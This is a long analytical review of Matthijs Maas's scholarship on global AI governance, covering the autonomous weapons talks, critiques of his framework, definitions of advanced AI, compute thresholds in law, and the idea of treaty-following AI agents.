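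Governance disruption could take any of its three forms here. The law of war already requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. Tallberg and colleagues point out that states could reinterpret these principles to cover autonomous weapons without changing the text, which would be legal development. Displacement would occur if software made the battlefield judgments that these principles have so far required of commanders. Destruction is a risk if the weapons become normal before anyone agrees on limits. Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons out of sympathy for its defence against Russia, and notes that Russia has cited arguments that lawyers once made for an exceptional case, NATO's intervention in Kosovo.

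Regime complexity helps explain how the talks have gone. A UN expert called for a moratorium in 2013, the CCW took up the subject in 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. In 2023 states asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of meetings in 2027 to negotiate a new protocol.

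The decision was left to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, then weakened the text step by step to win over Russia and the United States. On the last night, supporters were still offering to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia rejected that wording too. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and left open whether it would be binding.

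Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for international law, and considers the result a failure. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could take a more pessimistic view. Talks will continue, but any of the 128 countries that have ratified the convention can block an agreement in 2028, as Russia did in 2026.

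This outcome weakens the case that fragmentation makes governance faster. The CCW is a specialised forum within a fragmented system, so it might be expected to move faster than a global AI agency, but its members have discussed these weapons for more than a decade. The consensus rule and the interests of military powers have mattered more than the breadth of its mandate. Fragmentation still leaves other routes open. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* points to one, the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would. Løvold thinks states serious about rules must now pursue them outside the CCW.

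A treaty made elsewhere could have stricter rules but would probably lack the countries whose weapons matter most. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the states reluctant to accept a binding agreement include those that have the technology. Cihon and colleagues discuss a compromise of separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that a major power could join one without accepting the others. This might bring Russia or the United States into an agreement on testing, but it seems less likely to produce the limits on use that most campaigners want.

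### The objection about power

The Geneva talks also illustrate Chesterman's main objection to the book, which is that Maas often writes about what "we" should do to govern AI. Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of the word and argues that it blurs the differences between states, international institutions and companies, which hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use that power for a common purpose. In Geneva, most governments could have agreed on what "we" should do, but Russia and the United States did not want the same thing.

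Chesterman is even more concerned about companies. A few firms decide which frontier AI systems to build, how quickly to build them, what safeguards to include and when to release them. They also control much of the computing power that others need. Maas acknowledges the private sector's influence, but Chesterman thinks he treats it mainly as a question of how companies take part in state-run institutions. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, shows the limits of those institutions. States committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

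This power can extend into military affairs. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic clashed publicly with the US Department of Defense over its request that its Claude model not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A private company was trying to set a limit on lethal uses of AI while the states in the CCW still had no agreement on one. The department's resistance also supports Chesterman's qualification that governments have not become powerless. The United States has also used export controls to restrict access to advanced chips, for example. But the government's power depends on who is in office. The Biden administration also imposed controls on the weights of some advanced models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and its successor declined to enforce the rule.

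Rayón-Viña makes a related criticism of the chapter on governance disruption. She argues that it identifies the legal problems clearly but has less on who gains and loses from each reform, or on why those who benefit from secrecy and speed would accept restraint.

Maas had already answered a broader doubt about whether the multilateral system is in any condition to govern AI. He argued that governance can be effective without a centralised, worldwide and comprehensive treaty. He also argued that the political conditions for governing technology have often changed suddenly, sometimes beyond what people had thought possible, and could do so again.

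The point about treaties is sound, and it answers the simplest form of the objection, that nothing counts unless every major power signs. Chesterman himself notes that human rights norms grew partly from commitments that had wide support but imposed few obligations. But a less formal arrangement still needs someone to comply with it. In the autonomous weapons talks, Chesterman finds that states with a greater capacity to deploy the weapons have generally been less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. Changing the form of an agreement does not give these states a reason to want one, or persuade a company that expects to lose money or fall behind a competitor by complying.

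History supports Maas's point about political change, but it also tends to support Chesterman's explanation. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions require a crisis, as when the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He gives the Montreal Protocol as his example of swift action, though he considers climate change a closer warning for AI. The Trump administration's 2026 checks on frontier models are the sort of shift Maas has in mind, and they happened without a world war. But the checks were voluntary, so the companies kept the final decision.

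In his reply, Maas leaves open who would bring about such a shift and whether it would come before a disaster. These questions belong to the first step of his framework, which deals with a regime's political viability. Answering Chesterman would mean using that step to identify which states and companies can block a proposal, what they would lose by accepting it and who could change their minds. For frontier AI, much of the answer may lie in the domestic law of the few countries where the leading companies are based. The lenses are useful to those governments because they also apply to domestic law. They are much less useful to the roughly one hundred states outside all of the main AI initiatives, which would have to live with the results.

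## From the dissertation to LawAI and the 2025 book

After the dissertation, Maas worked more and more on advanced AI, whose largest effects had not yet happened. This made it awkward to use a method that starts with what a technology has changed. In his later work he is still concerned with effects, but he looks for something a regulator can check earlier, and for advanced AI he settles on capabilities.

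Maas held a research post at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where, according to CSER's *Matthijs Maas*, he studied how military AI might contribute to global catastrophes and how AI affects international law. In 2022, the Legal Priorities Project, which later became LawAI, hired him as a senior research fellow in law and AI. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard Law School in 2019 and later launched the project to find out which areas of legal research mattered most. Its staff looked at subjects including pandemic preparedness and institutional design before they decided that AI was the most important legal challenge and dropped the rest. The project still had a website under its old name in November 2023, when Maas announced three reports on advanced AI governance.

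### Sixty-nine terms for advanced AI

One of these reports, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), collects 101 definitions of 69 terms. Some of the terms were already important in law or politics. The EU's AI Act relies on "general-purpose AI", for example, and the British government focused its 2023 AI Safety Summit on "frontier AI".

Maas sorts the terms into four groups by what they describe. Some describe the form of a future system, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do most of what a human mind can. Others describe the path to it, such as "seed AI", a simple system that repeatedly improves itself. A third group, which includes "transformative AI", describes the sociotechnical change AI brings about. The last group describes risky capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at deceiving people.

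People define AI for different purposes, so he does not look for the best definition. Engineers trying to build it need to agree on which methods count and what they are aiming for. Scholars who study its place in society need terms that connect it with jobs, wars or elections. Regulators need definitions that companies can follow and courts can apply. "AGI" may inspire a laboratory, but a judge would struggle to decide whether a particular model had achieved it.

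A definition can also influence policy before anyone drafts a law. Maas cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by its likeness to human performance. Krafft and colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans may lead policymakers to think more about future threats. Once a term is in a statute, courts in many countries will give it its ordinary meaning, so "frontier AI" might come to cover something the experts who coined it never intended.

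Maas borrows a checklist for legal definitions from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, under which a good definition covers neither too much nor too little and is precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. He adds another suggestion from the literature, that a developer should be able to tell in advance, ideally before building a model, whether the law will apply to it.

### Defining AI by its effects

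Definitions based on societal effects do badly on that last test. Suppose a law required a licence for any model that would change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Neither the regulator nor a company about to train a model could know whether the model needed a licence, and economists might still disagree about it decades later. Maas warns that people may recognise transformative AI only in retrospect, after companies have deployed it throughout the economy. Regulators using such a definition would therefore face the Collingridge dilemma again.

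Maas still sees advantages in such terms. They keep attention on what happens to society, and people can discuss those changes without first settling whether a machine really thinks or which technical method will win. They also invite comparison with electricity or the steam engine, which historians know a good deal about, although he cautions that the comparisons may mislead. He concludes that these definitions suit research on society better than regulation. For regulation, he considers definitions based on risky capabilities the most promising, though many of them need more work.

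Regulators who follow this advice can still care mainly about effects. A government may ban lead in paint because lead harms children, and still define the banned paint by its lead content. But the wording then has to keep matching the reason for the ban.

### When a legal term stops matching its purpose

Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule's target does not match its purpose. Legislators write a rule about some object or practice, assuming it is a good proxy for what they care about. They may have misunderstood the technology from the start, or the technology may change until the proxy no longer works. The rule then becomes less effective, or even counterproductive.

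The American export threshold for supercomputers is one of his cases. After six revisions, it was about 436 times as high in 2001 as in 1991, doubling roughly every 14 months. Even so, Maas judges that the controls did less and less to stop adversaries from getting the computing power they needed, and may have damaged American security by holding back the country's technology industry.

His other main case is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The parties wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and the treaty forbids placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that could send a nuclear weapon into space and bring it down before it had circled the Earth, so strictly speaking the weapon was never in orbit.

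The two failures call for different precautions. The supercomputer figure went out of date because computers improved, which Congress and the export officials could have expected. The treaty failed because a state found a way around a particular phrase. The supercomputer figure was also much easier to correct, because the United States could raise it whenever it liked. Amending the treaty would have required the consent of other states, including one that benefited from the gap.

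### Thresholds for training compute

The closest modern equivalent of the supercomputer figure is a threshold for training compute, the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a LawAI publication, explains that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so a threshold can identify the models that deserve a regulator's attention. A threshold also avoids a problem with effects-based definitions, because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins.

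Legislators have adopted the idea. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. California's 2025 frontier AI transparency law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The Biden administration used the same number in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the next administration declined to enforce. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rules aimed to keep a large group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rules set at 10²⁶.

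These numbers may go out of date faster than the old one did. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. CSIS puts the training compute of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, among the strongest models of 2023 and 2024, at around 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold at that level soon covers many models far from the frontier.

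Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. If a government wants to watch the few most advanced developers, it has to keep raising the number. If it is worried about models that could help someone make a biological weapon, a fixed number could make sense, because a model does not become safer when newer ones overtake it.

Greater efficiency is a more serious problem for a rule meant to catch dangerous models, because it weakens the link between compute and capability. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) describes several newer, more efficient designs. Google DeepMind's Griffin, for example, performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text, which means roughly a sixth of the compute for models of equal size. If developers could repeat this at the frontier, a model that once needed 6 × 10²⁵ operations would need about 10²⁵, and might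 fall below the European threshold without being any less capable. Maas had made the general point in 2023, when he called compute a useful reference but possibly an "unstable proxy" for the capabilities of concern.

The European legislators allowed for this. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose one. The Commission's research service has also commissioned outside advice, including *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The threshold therefore works as a first filter, and the Commission can correct any misclassifications. California's threshold is more decisive, since a model below it is outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

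A treaty with a compute threshold would need a body like the Commission to update it. States could put the threshold in an annex and let a technical body revise it, but they would have to trust that body with decisions that might restrict their own companies. Without such a body, the threshold would have the faults of both of Maas's cases, going out of date as quickly as the supercomputer figure and being as hard to amend as the phrase "in orbit".

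### What the second 2023 review keeps

Maas's other long review from 2023, *Advanced AI Governance*, surveys research on the problems that advanced AI poses, the options for dealing with them and specific proposals. He estimates that it covers at most about 70 per cent of the relevant work.

The review keeps much of the content of the three lenses but no longer uses them as its structure. Maas divides the problem into "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine which policies could work. The technical parameters cover what AI systems will be like, when they will arrive and what "sociotechnical" impacts they will have. The deployment parameters concern who will build and use them. The governance parameters include public attitudes, existing law and AI's effects on the tools of law, the subject of the governance disruption lens. The review also includes historical studies of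 how societies reacted to earlier technologies, and advice on making rules that will last.

The order of analysis has changed, however. In the dissertation's method, a regulator looks at the effects of AI applications and asks whether they justify new rules. In the review, Maas puts forecasts of the technology before its effects, and lists many ways to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, from surveys of experts to interest rates in financial markets. This order is hard to avoid for systems that do not exist yet, but it leaves less room to ask whether a given change needs a new rule at all. Most people in the field already believe that governing advanced AI is a top priority, so they have less reason to ask.

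The review also gives more attention to the people who would have to act. Maas starts his list of key actors with AI companies and the suppliers of cloud services and chips, then asks what each actor could do to influence AI and how others might persuade it to. This partly answers Chesterman's objection about "we", which he raised in response to the book published two years later.

### What the book changes

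Oxford University Press published *Architectures of Global AI Governance* in September 2025, with more than 600 pages and over 3,000 footnotes. Chesterman notes that Maas expanded the dissertation to cover the mass adoption of AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the excitement about AI agents in 2025. Sociotechnical change remains the first lens, in chapter 4, with the four layers of AI and the six problem logics. Rayón-Viña finds the earlier chapters mostly descriptive and thinks the book becomes stimulating only at this point.

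The chapter's question of whether to regulate developers or users is more pressing with general-purpose models. Maas draws on past technologies to show the advantages and drawbacks of each approach. For example, a hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise patients' records knows far more about the risks to those patients than the developer does. But the hospital cannot retrain the model, and if the model can also explain how to make a nerve agent, regulating hospitals is the wrong way to address that risk.

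A government that decides to regulate developers will probably end up regulating capabilities, because a developer can test what a model can do before releasing it but cannot observe what millions of people will later do with it. This fits Maas's preference for capabilities over techniques in his final chapter.

The book also puts more weight on choice, a word that appears in its subtitle. The abstract in LawAI's *OUP Book* describes AI governance as a human decision and rejects the picture of AI as an uncontrollable wave. In Bennett Moses's account, by contrast, a technology usually arrives first and lawyers then deal with the consequences. Maas wants governments to influence which systems companies build. Rules about capabilities suit this aim because they can apply before a system reaches the public.

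### Has Maas abandoned the lens?

He arguably has. Bennett Moses warned against treating technology as the target of regulation, and a capability is a property of the technology, whose effects depend on who uses it. A model that is good at finding software flaws may help criminals break into a hospital's computers, or help the hospital fix the flaws first. A rule based only on the model's capability cannot distinguish between these uses.

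A focus on capabilities can also miss changes that come from modest systems. According to one definition that Maas collects in the 2023 review of concepts, AI resembles electricity in the breadth of its effects, and even "mundane" AI could make surveillance cheaper, reduce workers' share of income or concentrate markets among fewer companies. Models that pass safety tests could still have these effects. Someone also has to decide in advance which capabilities to test for, and Maas concedes that a complete list may be impossible.

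But the lens was always partly about what people are able to do. Schön defined technology as something that extends human capability, and Bennett Moses traced legal problems to actions that had previously been impossible. Testers who check whether a model would let an untrained person produce a dangerous virus are asking whether it makes a new kind of conduct possible, before anyone has tried it. Maas also chooses which capabilities matter by looking at their likely effects on society. A rule meant to prevent an engineered pandemic has to apply before those effects occur.

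This second view is much less convincing for structural shifts than for security threats and safety risks, where a few people with one capability, or a single faulty system, could do enormous damage. Whether AI puts many people out of work or pushes rival armies to decide faster depends on how widely people adopt it and how their competitors respond, which nobody can measure by testing a model in a laboratory. For those problems, governments still need to watch employment, markets and military planning, as they would under the original method.

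A capability is also a proxy, so rules about capabilities can go wrong in the same way as rules about supercomputers. If hospitals became much faster at repairing flaws than criminals were at exploiting them, restricting models that find flaws would make hospitals less safe. Legislators could reduce this risk by stating in the law which harm they want to prevent and requiring the regulator to check regularly whether the capability still leads to that harm.

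The way a law describes the capability matters too. A law could cover any model that equals or exceeds the best existing ones, but Maas points out that regulators would then have to keep updating the standard, and that a dangerous model could fall outside the rule once better ones appeared. He thinks a fixed list of dangerous capabilities would be less likely to go out of date, and less likely than a compute threshold to be misspecified. But it depends on tests that can detect or predict those capabilities before release, and he considers how to design such tests an open problem.

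### *Treaty-Following AI*

LawAI's page *Dr Matthijs M. Maas* lists *Treaty-Following AI* among his publications for December 2025. The title adapts "law-following AI", an idea from LawAI's Legal Frontiers team, which does the institute's more foundational research. Law-following AI agents are systems that act on someone's behalf but refuse to break the law. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes a workshop on the idea among the year's main events. A treaty-following agent would also refuse to breach international agreements. For example, an agent that manages a state's satellites would refuse an order that violated a space treaty.

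Sociotechnical change helps explain why anyone would want AI agents that follow treaties. If governments begin to act through AI agents, they will be doing something new, and the drafters of older treaties assumed that human officials would read the text and decide whether to obey it. The remedy, however, belongs mainly to the second lens, governance disruption. Software would take over part of the work of complying with a treaty, which is a form of displacement. This would go further than using AI to monitor treaties, because the agent would refuse to commit a breach rather than only report one.

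Maas's reservations about automating international law apply here too. A state might have to expose military secrets to prove that its agents had this constraint, and the treaties that states most want to enforce are often the ones whose meaning they dispute. A literal reading of "in orbit" allowed the Soviet weapon, so an agent might have refused to launch it only if it followed the treaty's purpose, and the Soviet Union would have had little reason to build such an agent.
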